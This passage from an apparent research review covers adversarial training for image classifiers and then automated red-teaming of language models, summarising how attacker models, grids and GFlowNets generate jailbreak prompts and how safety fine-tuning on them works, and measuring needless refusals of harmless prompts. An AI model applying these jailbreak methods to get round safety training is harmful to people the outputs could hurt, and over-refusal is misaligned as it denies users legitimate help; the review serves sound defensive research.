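Oddly, training on milder rain worked better even for the heaviest rain, with 66.1% for random rain and 70.2% for PGD on z, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.016). In the heaviest snow, the three methods that used the generator scored between 75.8% and 76.2%, so searching for the worst snow had no visible benefit over adding it at random. The ordinary and pixel-PGD networks scored below 70%. The networks trained with the generator had an advantage because, unlike those two, they had seen the test's kind of weather in training.

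In work on ordinary accuracy, *Semantic Synthesis over Brute-Force Search* (2026) also concludes that the variety of available transformations matters more than how cleverly a program searches them. It points out that RandAugment, a random method with only two settings, matched the accuracy of AutoAugment, which learns its alterations through a search that takes a lot of computation. Search seems to matter more for worst-case robustness. On ImageNet, Engstrom and colleagues found that training with random rotations and shifts raised accuracy on the worst-case ones only from 31.4% to 32.9%, while worst-of-10 training raised it to 52.8%.

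Recent work varies the search itself. *Evolutionary Computation for Trustworthy AI* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes two methods that use genetic algorithms. TRG-ASO changes PGD's settings as training goes on, while *IGAff* (2025) searches over rotations and similar changes, and the resulting images can be used for training. In *Learning Adversarial Augmentation Policies for Robust Garlic Seedling Detection* (2026), a second network learns which alterations are hard for each image and trains in alternation with the detector. For fake news detection, *MANTIS* (2026) prepares six rewritten versions of each news item in advance and trains on whichever one currently has the highest loss. The versions stay fixed, like the tests in test-and-retrain, but the choice among them changes with the network.

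## Adversarial training with several attacks and more data

SENSEI and the weather generators added variety to adversarial training by changing how the attack could alter an image. Researchers had proposed training on more varied adversarial examples as early as 2016, and have since tried other sources of variety, including several perturbation sets at once and millions of new images. To add robustness beyond adversarial training, a testing tool has to improve on the networks these methods produce.

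### Early proposals to vary the examples

In *Adversarial Diversity and Hard Positive Generation*, Rozsa, Rudd and Boult present a "hot/cold" method that makes an adversarial example for each wrong class, whereas FGSM makes only one per image. The method sets a positive target for the wrong class's score (hot), a negative one for the correct class's score (cold) and zero for the rest, then works backwards through the network to find the pixel changes that move the scores towards those targets. For a handwritten 9, this gives nine directions, one towards each other digit. A line search finds the smallest change along each direction that fools the network. The researchers also made "hard positives" by going 5% further.

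They fine-tuned small MNIST networks on different sets of these images and tested them on 70,000 other adversarial images.

| Images used for fine-tuning | Adversarial images misclassified | Ordinary images misclassified |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.2% | 0.94% |
| FGSM | 31.1% | 0.79% |
| Hot/cold, five wrong classes | 21.5% | 0.72% |
| Hot/cold, nine wrong classes | 21.1% | 0.68% |
| Hot/cold, nine wrong classes, 5% further | 14.9% | 0.67% |

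Rozsa and colleagues conclude that diversity improves training, but going from five wrong classes to nine barely helped, while pushing the same number of images slightly further past the decision boundary cut error by another six points. The evaluation also favoured their method, since 12 of its 14 kinds of adversarial image were hot/cold images. Quantity may explain part of the gain, because the nine-class sets contained about 340,000 images, whereas a method that made one example per image yielded fewer than 38,000.

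Baluja and Fischer (2017), in *Adversarial Transformation Networks*, trained a second network to turn images into adversarial examples. The results could look quite different from ordinary pixel noise. In one example, the generator darkened the lines on a runway until a classifier classified a space shuttle as a zebra. But much of the variety came from using generators of different designs, and some generators added nearly the same pattern in the same place to every image.

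Baluja and Fischer suggested training several generators against the current classifier, adding their images to each batch, and replacing any generator that stopped fooling it. This would have kept the examples varied and up to date, but they did not try it.

### Different starting points and target classes

PGD can vary its search without leaving its perturbation set. Mądry and colleagues already used random starting points, but a random start does not guarantee that the attack will try every wrong class. Gowal, Uesato and colleagues (2019), in *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing*, introduced MultiTargeted, which runs PGD separately for each wrong class t and maximises

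$$\hat L_t(x) = z_t(x) - z_y(x).$$

Here z_t and z_y are the network's raw scores for a wrong class t and the correct class y. The network makes a mistake when z_t − z_y is positive for any wrong class t.

Suppose an input is a single number, which the attacker can change by any δ from −1 to 1. The wrong class's score minus the correct class's score is 0.5δ − 0.8 for class 1 and −0.9δ − 0.8 for class 2, and the attack succeeds if either difference is positive. Ordinary PGD increases whichever difference is larger. If δ starts positive, that is class 1's, and the attack fails, ending at δ = 1 with a difference of −0.3. If δ starts negative, it is class 2's, and the attack succeeds, ending at δ = −1 with a difference of 0.1. At least one of two random starts therefore succeeds 75% of the time, while running PGD once for each wrong class always succeeds. Gowal, Uesato and colleagues prove that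 this guarantee for one run per wrong class holds for any linear classifier with a convex perturbation set.

On real adversarially trained networks, MultiTargeted had little advantage over PGD. Each attack ran 180 times per image, with 1,000 steps per run. On Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, PGD reduced accuracy to 44.51% and MultiTargeted to 44.05%. Taking the worst result across all the variants tested lowered it only to 44.03%. On the MNIST network, plain PGD with many random starts did slightly better than MultiTargeted, probably because that network's scores change less smoothly around each image.

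So diverse tests have limited room to help by searching the same set better, at least for this CIFAR-10 network. A tool like DeepSensor, which finds more wrong labels per seed than its rivals, might expose another half a point of failures that PGD missed. Gowal, Uesato and colleagues did not train on their examples, so their results don't show whether repairing those failures would help with new images.

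### Training against several perturbation sets

There is more room outside the set. *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, by Florian Tramèr and Dan Boneh, gives two ways to train against sets S₁ to S_n at the same time. The "max" method attacks each image once within every set and trains on the strongest result:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{i}\,\max_{\delta\in S_i} L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big].$$

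The "avg" method trains on all the results:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_{\delta\in S_i} L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big].$$

The sets usually differ in how they measure the size of a change. The standard L∞ limit caps the change to each pixel at ε. Other sets use L1 or L2 limits. An L1 limit lets an attacker change a few pixels a lot.

Some of these sets conflict, as Tramèr and Boneh prove for a task with one strong feature, which usually equals the correct label (+1 or −1), and many weak features, each slightly correlated with it. For example, there might be 10,000 weak features, each averaging 0.02 in the direction of the correct label with a standard deviation of 1. Their sum then averages 200 in that direction with a standard deviation of 100, so its sign gives the correct label about 98% of the time. An L∞ attacker who can change every feature by 0.04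 moves that average to −200 but hardly affects the strong feature. An L1 attacker whose changes can total at most 2 can flip the strong feature but can move the sum of the weak ones by only 2. Whichever features a classifier relies on, one of the attackers can defeat it, and its error averaged over the two attacks is at least 50%, no better than always giving the same answer.

The trade-off is smaller on real images. On CIFAR-10, a network trained only against L∞ changes of up to 4/255 had 71.0% accuracy under that attack, but only 8.7% when the attacker could choose between an L∞ change and a rotation and shift. A network trained with the max method on both kinds of change had 65.7% accuracy when the attacker had the same choice. Without any conflict between the two, it might have reached 71.0%, so the trade-off lowered accuracy by about five points, while including rotations and shifts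 in training raised it by 57. This strongly supports the idea that diversity helps by covering alterations outside the original set.

Protecting a network against each kind of change separately does not protect it as well against mixtures. When Tramèr and Boneh let the attacker combine a partial rotation and shift with a partial pixel change, the max-trained network's accuracy fell from 65.7% to 56.0%. DeepHunter can find such failures, but so can adversarial training with a combined attack like Hsiung and colleagues'.

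### Combining the attacks at every step

The max and avg methods run their attacks separately, so an L∞ attack never benefits from a promising L1 step. Maini, Wong and Kolter (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, merged them into a single attack called multi steepest descent (MSD). From the current change δ, it tries one step of each type p, projects each result back into its own set, and keeps the one with the highest loss:

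$$\delta_p^{(t+1)}=\Pi_{S_p}\big(\delta^{(t)}+v_p(\delta^{(t)})\big),\qquad \delta^{(t+1)}=\arg\max_{\delta_p^{(t+1)}}L(\theta,x+\delta_p^{(t+1)},y).$$

Here v_p is the step that raises the loss fastest for a given step size in norm p. The attack may take an L∞ step, then two L1 steps, then an L2 step, always continuing from the best point so far.

The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 under a wide range of attacks, some of which used no gradients. In the last column, an image counts as correct only if the network classified it correctly under every attack.

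| Training | Unaltered | L∞ (0.03) | L2 (0.5) | L1 (12) | All attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ only | 83.3% | 50.7% | 57.3% | 16.0% | 15.6% |
| L2 only | 90.2% | 28.3% | 61.6% | 46.6% | 27.5% |
| L1 only | 73.3% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 7.9% | 0.0% |
| Max | 81.0% | 44.9% | 61.7% | 39.4% | 34.9% |
| Avg | 84.6% | 42.5% | 65.0% | 54.0% | 40.6% |
| MSD | 81.1% | 48.0% | 64.3% | 53.0% | 47.0% |

Compared with L∞ training alone, MSD lost 2.7 points of accuracy under L∞ attacks and gained 31.4 against all the attacks together. Averaging over the three sets gained 25 of the 31.4 points, and MSD's better search added the other 6.4. SENSEI's results had much the same pattern.

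The table also shows how well networks resist kinds of change they weren't trained on. The L∞ network did almost as well under L2 attacks as the network trained on them, but it collapsed under L1 attacks. The L2 network's robustness carried over better to L1 attacks and worse to L∞ attacks. A tester looking for what PGD training missed therefore has to try several kinds of change, because robustness to one unfamiliar kind is a poor guide to robustness to another.

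The network in the L1-only row did badly even against L1 attacks, the type it had trained on. It resisted gradient-based L1 attacks reasonably well but not gradient-free ones. Tramèr and Boneh found a similar problem on MNIST and traced it to filters that ignore pixel values below a threshold. Most MNIST pixels are black, so a small change leaves these filters switched off and the gradient at zero. PGD then has no gradient to follow, although a larger change to a few pixels would still fool the network. Training on PGD examples can encourage this, because masking the gradient lowers the training loss just as real robustness would.

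On MNIST, Maini and colleagues got 58.4% accuracy against all attacks with MSD, compared with 42.1% for max and 34.9% for avg, partly because MSD networks had fewer threshold filters. Training on examples from a gradient-free test generator has its best chance of adding robustness in cases like this. DeepSensor's swarm search or a random fuzzer could find failures that adversarial training has hidden from gradient attacks. A fair test would run such a generator on an MSD-trained network, since a better gradient attack already fixes part of the problem.

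### Robust overfitting

Continued adversarial training on the same images eventually makes a model less robust on new ones. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, tracked robust accuracy on test images throughout training. It peaked early, usually just after the first cut in the learning rate, and then fell, while the loss on attacked training images kept improving. The table shows accuracy under L∞ attacks of size 8/255 (4/255 for ImageNet).

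| Dataset | Best point in training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 61.0% | 54.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 56.8% | 48.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 28.1% | 21.4% |
| ImageNet | 37.3% | 14.5% |

Stopping at the best point made plain PGD training about as good as TRADES, a later method that balances ordinary and robust accuracy and had seemed a substantial advance. (The best point is slightly flattering, because Rice and colleagues picked it using the test images.)

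This overfitting affects any attempt to show that testing improves an adversarially trained network. If the starting network was trained to the end, a short round of retraining might gain several points just by undoing some of the overfitting, whatever tests it used. The comparison should therefore start from the best checkpoint, chosen on separate validation images.

Rice and colleagues also tried common remedies for overfitting, including blanking out parts of images and blending pairs of them. None did better than stopping training early, except adding unlabelled images from outside the training set, which gave higher robust accuracy at some points in training. Altered copies of the same images apparently add too little new information. Consistent with this, AutoAugment never improved on plain adversarial fine-tuning under AutoAttack in Ghamizi and colleagues' audit.

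### Generated images and complementarity

In *Improving Robustness using Generated Data*, Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues (2021) explain the difference by distinguishing diversity from complementarity. Altered copies of varied training images are diverse but stay close to the originals. Complementary images come from the same underlying distribution without duplicating the training set, such as new pictures of cats and lorries for CIFAR-10.

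They obtained such pictures from image generators that had learned only from the original training set. Their method has three steps:

1. Train an image generator and an ordinary classifier f_NR on the 50,000 training images.
2. Generate a million or more new images and let f_NR label them.
3. Train a robust classifier on a mixture of original and generated images, attacking each one with PGD.

The robust classifier's objective is

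$$\min_\theta\;\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{train}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S}L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big]+(1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{generated}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S}L(\theta,x+\delta,f_{NR}(x))\Big],$$

where α is the weight on the original images. The attack and the perturbation set are the same in both parts, so the added diversity is entirely in the seeds.

To measure complementarity, they took 10,000 images from each source and used another network's features to find each image's nearest neighbour among the training images, the test images and the other images from the same source. Ideally, a third of the neighbours would come from each of these sets. The last column gives the robust accuracy of a WideResNet-28-10 trained with a million images from that source. Without these extra images, robust accuracy averaged 54.4%.

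| Source | Nearest to training image | Nearest to test image | Nearest to same source | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blended training images (mixup) | 90.3% | 3.9% | 5.8% | not tested |
| Blurry random images | 0.1% | 0.2% | 99.7% | 55.4% |
| VDVAE | 12.0% | 12.1% | 75.9% | 55.5% |
| BigGAN | 15.0% | 14.8% | 70.2% | 56.0% |
| StyleGAN2 | 28.1% | 27.2% | 44.7% | 58.2% |
| DDPM | 29.3% | 29.2% | 41.5% | 60.7% |

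DDPM, a diffusion model (which makes images by gradually removing noise), came closest to the ideal and raised robust accuracy by 6.3 points. StyleGAN2 scored better on a standard measure of image quality but helped less. This suggests that complementarity predicts usefulness better than image quality does. However, five sources are too few to be sure, and Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues warn that their measure of distance is inaccurate.

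Even the blurry, unrealistic images, which came from a simple statistical summary of each class's pixels, raised robust accuracy by 0.9 points. The labels did not have to be perfect either. Robust accuracy still reached 58.2% when the classifier that assigned them was only 74.5% accurate on test images.

These results are good evidence that diversity adds robustness by supplying more data. But the new images helped even though nobody selected them for coverage, uncertainty or failure. In the audit, selecting existing training images by such measures usually made the result worse.

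### Larger generated datasets and the current record

More and better generated images have produced most of the later progress on CIFAR-10. *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2023) reached 70.69% robust accuracy at ε = 8/255 by switching to a newer diffusion model. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) then used more data and computation. The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack, except in the first three rows, which give the lower of the accuracies under AutoAttack and under a combination of attacks that includes MultiTargeted.

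| Generated images | Network | Unaltered images | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | WideResNet-70-16 | 85.3% | 57.1% |
| 1 million | WideResNet-70-16 | 86.9% | 63.6% |
| 100 million | WideResNet-70-16 | 88.7% | 66.1% |
| 300 million | WideResNet-94-16 | 93.7% | 73.7% |

The extra data improved ordinary accuracy as well as robustness. Smaller networks also gained, with a ResNet-18 rising from 50.6% to 58.5% when trained with 100 million generated images. TwinFuzz's CIFAR-10 networks started from a much weaker baseline than any of these.

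According to *VanillaBench*, the most robust CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench as of July 2026 was MeanSparse, also a WideResNet-94-16. Its accuracy was 75.28% under AutoAttack and 93.6% on unaltered images, where the best ordinary classifiers reach 99.5%. For CIFAR-100, *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) ranks Wang, Pang and colleagues' model first, with a robust accuracy of 42.67%. The paper also ranks Bartoldson and colleagues' model first for CIFAR-10, ahead of MeanSparse, so its rankings may come from an older copy of the leaderboard.

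These records each apply to one norm and one size of change, as does each of the four leaderboard tracks that *VanillaBench* covers. A high rank is therefore no evidence of robustness to L1 changes, rotations or fog. For this reason, *Auto-ART* (2026), a tool for automated robustness testing, also attacks models from the L∞ leaderboard under L1 and L2 limits. When a network is tested on changes it never trained on, a network that also trained on those changes, as in Maini and colleagues' experiments, is a more relevant comparison than the 75% figure.

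### How much more data can achieve

Bartoldson and colleagues' record network took more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations to train. It saw 500 million samples, presumably with some repeats, including one original CIFAR-10 image for every seven generated ones. To find out how far this approach could go, Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks of different sizes on different amounts of data and fitted the loss on attacked images with the formula

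$$L(N,D)=\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}+E.$$

N is the number of weights and D the number of training images. The first two terms shrink as the network and dataset grow, but E remains. In the full version, B and E also depend on the quality of the generated images. The formula was useful for dividing a fixed amount of computation between network size and training data. With the same computation as Wang, Pang and colleagues used, a network less than a third the size of theirs, trained on more data, reached 71.59%.

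The fitted curves level off at about 90% robust accuracy, even with unlimited perfect data. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that matching human performance would take around 10³⁰ operations, a billion times more than their record network used. Extrapolating that far is very uncertain, but even a much smaller increase would be impractical. Other sources of robustness, perhaps including better-chosen tests, would be valuable if they could reduce the computation needed.

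Some of the remaining failures may not be mistakes. Three members of the research team and GPT-4 classified the 2,629 attacked images that had fooled the record network. The researchers judged that 727 no longer showed a recognisable object of the labelled class. In 39% of these, the network and most of the people gave the same wrong answer, because the attack had made the image look like a different object. Leaving out the 727 images raises the network's accuracy from 73.7% to 79.5%.

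The people averaged 90.5% accuracy on the full test set, assuming they would have correctly classified every image that the network did. This is close to the predicted ceiling, but the agreement may be partly luck. The same people misclassified more than a tenth of the 2,629 images even before the attack, so the attack did not cause all of their errors.

The label assumption can therefore fail even at ε = 8/255, where most researchers take it for granted. This affects adversarial training as well as evaluation, since Bartoldson and colleagues found in preliminary tests that training attacks can also produce invalid images. A generator that found varied failures and reliably discarded invalid images could supply cleaner training examples than PGD does, but the testing studies have hardly explored this advantage.

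## Varied attack prompts and safety training in language models

Developers of language models face a similar question. They train a model to refuse harmful requests, then look for prompts that still get a harmful answer (red-teaming) and train the model to refuse those too. In automated red-teaming, an attacker model usually writes the prompts, a target model answers them, and a classifier or judge scores how harmful the answers are.

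Attack prompts have no perturbation limit ε. *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues, 2026) points out that a prompt does not have to preserve the meaning of an original prompt, because the model should avoid harmful output whatever the prompt. A model may resist an elaborate, optimised attack and still comply when someone puts the request in the past tense or another language. Nobody can list all such rewordings, so varied tests look especially useful. The equivalent of a wrong label is a training example that teaches the model to refuse a harmless question.

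### Why rewarding success alone leads to repetition

Suppose an attacker can write three prompts, A, B and C, with harm scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3. Always writing A gives an average reward of 0.9, and any use of B or C lowers it. An attacker trained only to maximise its average reward should therefore write A every time, even if B exposes a different fault.

Developers usually penalize the attacker for straying from ordinary language. In theory, the best attacker under this penalty still produces a mixture of prompts, but in practice training often converges on a few. Kwon, Baek and colleagues (2026), in *Stable-GFlowNet*, trained an attacker with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method. About 92% of its 1,024 prompts succeeded, but they included only three distinct attacks. An extra reward for novelty raised the number of distinct attacks to four but cut the success rate to 37%.

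### Rainbow Teaming's grid

Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues (2024), in *Rainbow Teaming*, avoid this repetition with quality-diversity search, which keeps the best solution of each type instead of the best overall. Their grid has ten categories of risk, such as fraud, and ten styles of attack, such as role play. Each of its 100 cells holds one prompt, and the search repeats these steps:

1. It picks a prompt from the grid at random, and a different cell to fill, favouring cells whose current prompts work badly.
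2. A language model rewrites the prompt to fit the new cell's risk category and then its style.
3. The search discards the result if its wording is too close to that of the prompt it came from.
4. The target answers the new prompt, and a judge compares this answer with the answer to the cell's current prompt. The prompt with the more harmful answer gets the cell.

A very successful fraud prompt therefore cannot replace a weaker prompt about violence. After 2,000 rounds, about 92% of the prompts in the grid worked against Llama 2-chat 7B, a model with seven billion weights.

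The grid alone does not guarantee variety, because near-copies of one prompt can fill many cells. Samvelyan and colleagues measured diversity mainly by how much wording the prompts shared. Removing the similarity check in step 3 raised the success rate to 99%, but it also raised the score for this overlap from 0.42 to 0.79.

They then fine-tuned the target on 1,200 prompts from 12 grids, paired with refusals written by a larger model.

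| Test | Attack success before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 300 prompts from three other grids | 92% | 0.3% |
| New Rainbow Teaming run on the tuned model | 92% | 39% |
| PAIR, a different attack | 14% | 0% |

The new run gives a more realistic picture because it could find weaknesses that remained after training. PAIR, in which a language model repeatedly refines a prompt for one harmful request, had too little success before training to be much of a test. Accuracy on mathematics and general knowledge fell by less than a point, and a helpfulness score fell from 0.518 to 0.513. Samvelyan and colleagues did not train a control model on 1,200 repetitive prompts, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from variety.

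*Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a method that first generates varied goals and then generates an attack for each one.

### Sampling prompts in proportion to reward

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Learning diverse attacks on large language models for robust red-teaming*, have no grid. They train the attacker to write each prompt with a probability proportional to its reward, using a method called a GFlowNet. If the rewards for A, B and C were simply their harm scores, the attacker would write them 45%, 40% and 15% of the time. The actual reward is

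$$R(x)=\exp\Big(\tfrac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{y}\big[\log p(\text{harmful}\mid x,y)\big]\Big)\cdot p_{\text{ref}}(x)^{1/\gamma}.$$

The left-hand factor depends on the classifier's harm scores for the target's answers y. The right-hand factor is larger for more natural prompts, as measured by an ordinary language model. The constants β and γ set how strongly each factor counts. Lee and colleagues used β = 0.1, which raises the harm score to the tenth power when it is the same for every answer. If A, B and C were equally natural, the attacker would then write A 76% of the time, B 24% and C almost never, so proportional sampling can still be quite narrow.

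Training minimises

$$\big(\log Z+\log p_\theta(x)-\log R(x)\big)^2,$$

where p_θ(x) is the attacker's probability of writing x, and Z is an estimate of the total reward over all possible prompts. If the loss is zero for every prompt, the probabilities are exactly proportional to the rewards.

Balancing β and γ was difficult, so Lee and colleagues added another stage. They collected the search's natural-sounding prompts with high harm scores and trained a new attacker to imitate them all equally. This raised the success rate against Gemma-2b-it, a small Google model, from 11.6% to 85.2%. They measured diversity as the average distance between prompts' embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning.

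For safety training, six copies of Gemma were each fine-tuned on 1,024 prompts from a different method, paired with refusals that Gemma itself had written. The copy trained on prompts from the full method failed on 3.75% of new prompts from the same attacker. The other five copies failed on 81–92% of those prompts. Scores on six general benchmarks changed by about one point at most.

Lee and colleagues also conclude that their training protects against other reinforcement learning attackers. But those attackers' prompts failed against all six tuned copies, so this test could not distinguish good training from bad. They did not train a new attacker against the tuned model, so the 3.75% should be compared with Rainbow Teaming's 0.3%, not its 39%.

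### The two remedies against each other

Kwon and colleagues compared both methods on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, along with their own improved GFlowNet. Theirs removes the need to estimate Z by comparing prompts in pairs:

$$\Big[\log\frac{p_\theta(x_1)}{p_\theta(x_2)}-\log\frac{R(x_1)}{R(x_2)}\Big]^2.$$

With plain harm scores as rewards, this is zero for A and B when the attacker writes A 1.125 times as often as B (0.9/0.8). The method also ignores small differences in reward, which may be noise, and gives gibberish no reward.

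The table shows attack success before and after fine-tuning on each method's prompts. A distinct attack is a group of successful prompts with similar embeddings.

| Source of attacks | Distinct attacks in 1,024 | Untuned | Tuned on Rainbow Teaming | Tuned on GFlowNet | Tuned on Stable-GFlowNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rainbow Teaming | 33 | 66.1% | 1.8% | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| GFlowNet | 18 | 93.8% | 64.1% | 4.7% | 0.03% |
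| Stable-GFlowNet | 134 | 92.6% | 83.2% | 22.5% | 0.8% |

A model can thus learn to refuse nearly everything from one generator and still fail on most prompts from another. Stable-GFlowNet had the most distinct attacks and gave the best protection, but the number of distinct attacks does not explain the whole ranking. Rainbow Teaming had more of them than the older GFlowNet, and its prompts protected the model much less. The fixed grid may be part of the reason, since it limits the search to chosen topics and styles. Kwon and colleagues blame the grid for a related weakness, the poor results of Rainbow Teaming's own attacks against the tuned models. (The 64.1% is uncertain, with a standard deviation of 29 points over three trials.)

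Yun, St-Charles and colleagues (2025), in *Active Attacks*, found that Lee and colleagues' GFlowNet search could produce similar prompts that still scored as fairly diverse by embedding distance. The example prompts they showed from that search were all about finding out where someone lives. Yun and colleagues therefore also measured how well the prompts spread over a classifier's 11 categories of harm.

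They address this by changing the target model during the search. Periodically, they fine-tune the target to refuse the prompts found so far, which removes the reward for repeating them, and reset the attacker to its original weights. This is closer to adversarial training because each new attacker runs against an updated target, though the updates happen once a round rather than at every training step. At the end, they fine-tune the original target model on the prompts from all rounds together. The extra fine-tuning added only 6% to the running time.

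The next table gives attack success averaged over four small models, each tuned on 1,024 prompts from one method. REINFORCE is a basic reinforcement learning method with no reward for variety.

| Tuned on | REINFORCE attacks | GFlowNet attacks | Active Attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 92.2% | 96.6% | 88.8% |
| REINFORCE | 0.02% | 37.2% | 55.0% |
| GFlowNet | 6.6% | 2.1% | 28.1% |
| Active Attacks | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.4% |

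For the same number of prompts, more varied sets protected better against unfamiliar attackers. This is good evidence that variety helps within test-and-retrain. However, the attackers had finished training before the final fine-tuning, so even the 0.4% did not come from a new search against the finished model.

Some of the "attacks" were also ordinary questions. One was about the usual treatment for tetanus, and the classifier labelled the answer as unsafe specialised advice. A model that learns to refuse such questions becomes less useful, and the six general benchmarks on which Yun and colleagues found no loss do not measure these refusals.

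### Varied prompts on top of adversarial training

Words are discrete, so PGD cannot change them by small amounts, and adversarial training for language models usually perturbs the model's internal representations of the text instead. Continuous adversarial training (CAT) perturbs the embeddings of the prompt's words, and latent adversarial training (LAT) perturbs the activations in later layers. Both methods search for the perturbation that makes a harmful answer most likely and train the model to refuse despite it.

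Hu and colleagues argue that CAT covers inputs close to each training prompt well but misses prompts that are worded differently. To add variety, they use a diffusion language model, which can generate a prompt from its answer. For each harmful behaviour in the training set, they generated 1,000 prompts from the start of a compliant answer and kept the 16 that worked best on the target model. They then applied CAT to these prompts, a combination they call distributional adversarial training (DAT). They gave all the methods they trained the same number of updates.

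The evaluation used 100 harmful behaviours from a different benchmark. "Any attack" is the share of behaviours for which at least one of five attacks succeeded. The last column gives the model's compliance rate on XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that sound dangerous. All figures are for Llama 3 8B.

| Training | GCG | PAIR | Best-of-N | Diffusion prompts | Any attack | XSTest compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
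| None added | 39% | 30% | 99% | 98% | 100% | 66.0% |
| CAT | 4% | 13% | 0% | 88% | 88% | 46.4% |
| LAT | 9% | 15% | 0% | 94% | 94% | 44.4% |
| MixAT | 4% | 3% | 2% | 77% | 77% | 45.6% |
| Varied prompts only | 20% | 13% | 88% | 23% | 88% | 53.6% |
| DAT (both) | 8% | 8% | 0% | 32% | 36% | 46.4% |

GCG uses gradients to find a string of text that makes a model give a harmful answer, and Best-of-N tries many random variations of a prompt. MixAT is an adversarial training method that combines GCG with continuous perturbations.

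Yan and colleagues' study of image models did not include this combination. Training on varied prompts alone left the model vulnerable to Best-of-N, and CAT alone left it vulnerable to the diffusion prompts. Training with both (DAT) reduced each weakness. The overall failure rate was 36% with DAT, compared with 88% with CAT, and compliance fell no further. Varied tests therefore added robustness beyond what the same amount of adversarial training on a fixed set of prompts provided.

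But the same diffusion model generated both the training prompts and the attack that accounts for nearly all of this gain. Against the other attacks, DAT was about as good as CAT, slightly worse on GCG and slightly better on PAIR. The tested behaviours were new, so Llama had learned more than a list of requests, but there is little sign that DAT gave it extra protection against unfamiliar attack methods. The evidence is stronger for Qwen2.5-14B. DAT lowered its overall failure rate from 93% to 18%, and did better than CAT on GCG (5% against 9%), PAIR (0% against 14%) and Best-of-N (2% against 11%). But XSTest compliance fell further, from 54.4% with CAT to 46.4% with DAT.

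Hu and colleagues also increased the number of training prompts per behaviour from one to 16, which reduced the success rate of diffusion prompts on Llama from 54% to 22%. When they trained on the 16 least effective prompts, at the same level of compliance, 61% of behaviours remained vulnerable. One effective prompt was thus better than 16 varied but less effective ones, much as CLOVER's uniformly strong tests were best for image models.

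### Varied perturbations inside the model

Variety can also come from the internal perturbations. Ordinary LAT uses one at a time, which Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment* (a different team from QuoTe's), replace with a set of up to 512. Each is a direction v_k that the attack adds to the activations in an early layer. Its effect c_k is the average change it causes in a deeper layer over a batch of harmful prompts. The attack chooses the directions to maximise the nuclear norm of the matrix of effects,

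$$\max_{v_1,\dots,v_K}\;\big\|[c_1,\dots,c_K]\big\|_*,\qquad \|v_k\|_2=1.$$

The nuclear norm is the sum of a matrix's singular values, and it grows when the effects are large and point in different directions. For two effects of length 1, it is 1.41 if they are identical and 2 if they are at right angles. No harmful target answer is necessary. Given the same request, the model complied directly, played a role, wrote code or switched language, depending on the direction.

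In a test on Qwen2.5-7B, the 64 most dissimilar directions gave as much protection as all 512, and both gave more than LAT with a single direction. Chen and colleagues conclude that variety matters and the number of directions does not. The test doesn't establish this because it didn't include a set of 64 similar or randomly chosen directions, which might have given as much protection.

Dabas, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Déjà Vu*, find that new jailbreaks (prompts that get round safety training) mostly recombine a common set of older tactics, or "skills". They train models on diverse combinations of these skills and report better robustness to unseen attacks, with few needless refusals. They conclude that both covering more skills and adding more data matter.

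Good results do not always require training on varied attacks. *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (2026) describes latent adversarial training (LAT) on just 66 harmless statements from personality questionnaires, with no attack prompts. The trained model had near-zero failure rates on direct requests and five jailbreak methods. This result might not hold against a generator like Hu and colleagues', since their LAT model resisted most attacks but still failed on 94% of behaviours under diffusion prompts.

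### The cost in needless refusals

A model that refuses every prompt withstands all of these attacks. Similarly, Yan and colleagues' VGG-16 seemed to gain robustness to PGD because it lost its ability to classify. A low failure rate is therefore hard to interpret without also testing the model on harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones.

Chen and colleagues ran such a test. The jailbreak scores in this table are averages over seven attacks, on a scale from 0 to 100 where lower is safer.

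| Model | Training | Jailbreak score | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | None added | 15.7 | 10.0% |
| | LAT | 6.6 | 38.4% |
| | DAT | 6.3 | 27.4% |
| | Varied directions | 4.2 | 19.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | None added | 29.4 | 5.6% |
| | LAT | 10.2 | 21.5% |
| | DAT | 8.7 | 15.4% |
| | Varied directions | 4.1 | 12.5% |
| Mistral 7B | None added | 50.8 | 1.2% |
| | LAT | 12.7 | 4.7% |
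| | DAT | 10.9 | 3.3% |
| | Varied directions | 5.3 | 4.2% |

Both methods that add variety were safer than LAT on all three models and refused fewer harmless prompts, so their advantage over LAT does not come from refusing more. All three methods still made the models refuse more than before. On Llama, about three-quarters of the varied directions' advantage over DAT comes from one attack, which disguises requests as code. The refusal figures may favour Chen and colleagues' method because its training data included 1,000 other harmless prompts from the same benchmark. Chen and colleagues do not say whether the rival methods' training data also included them.

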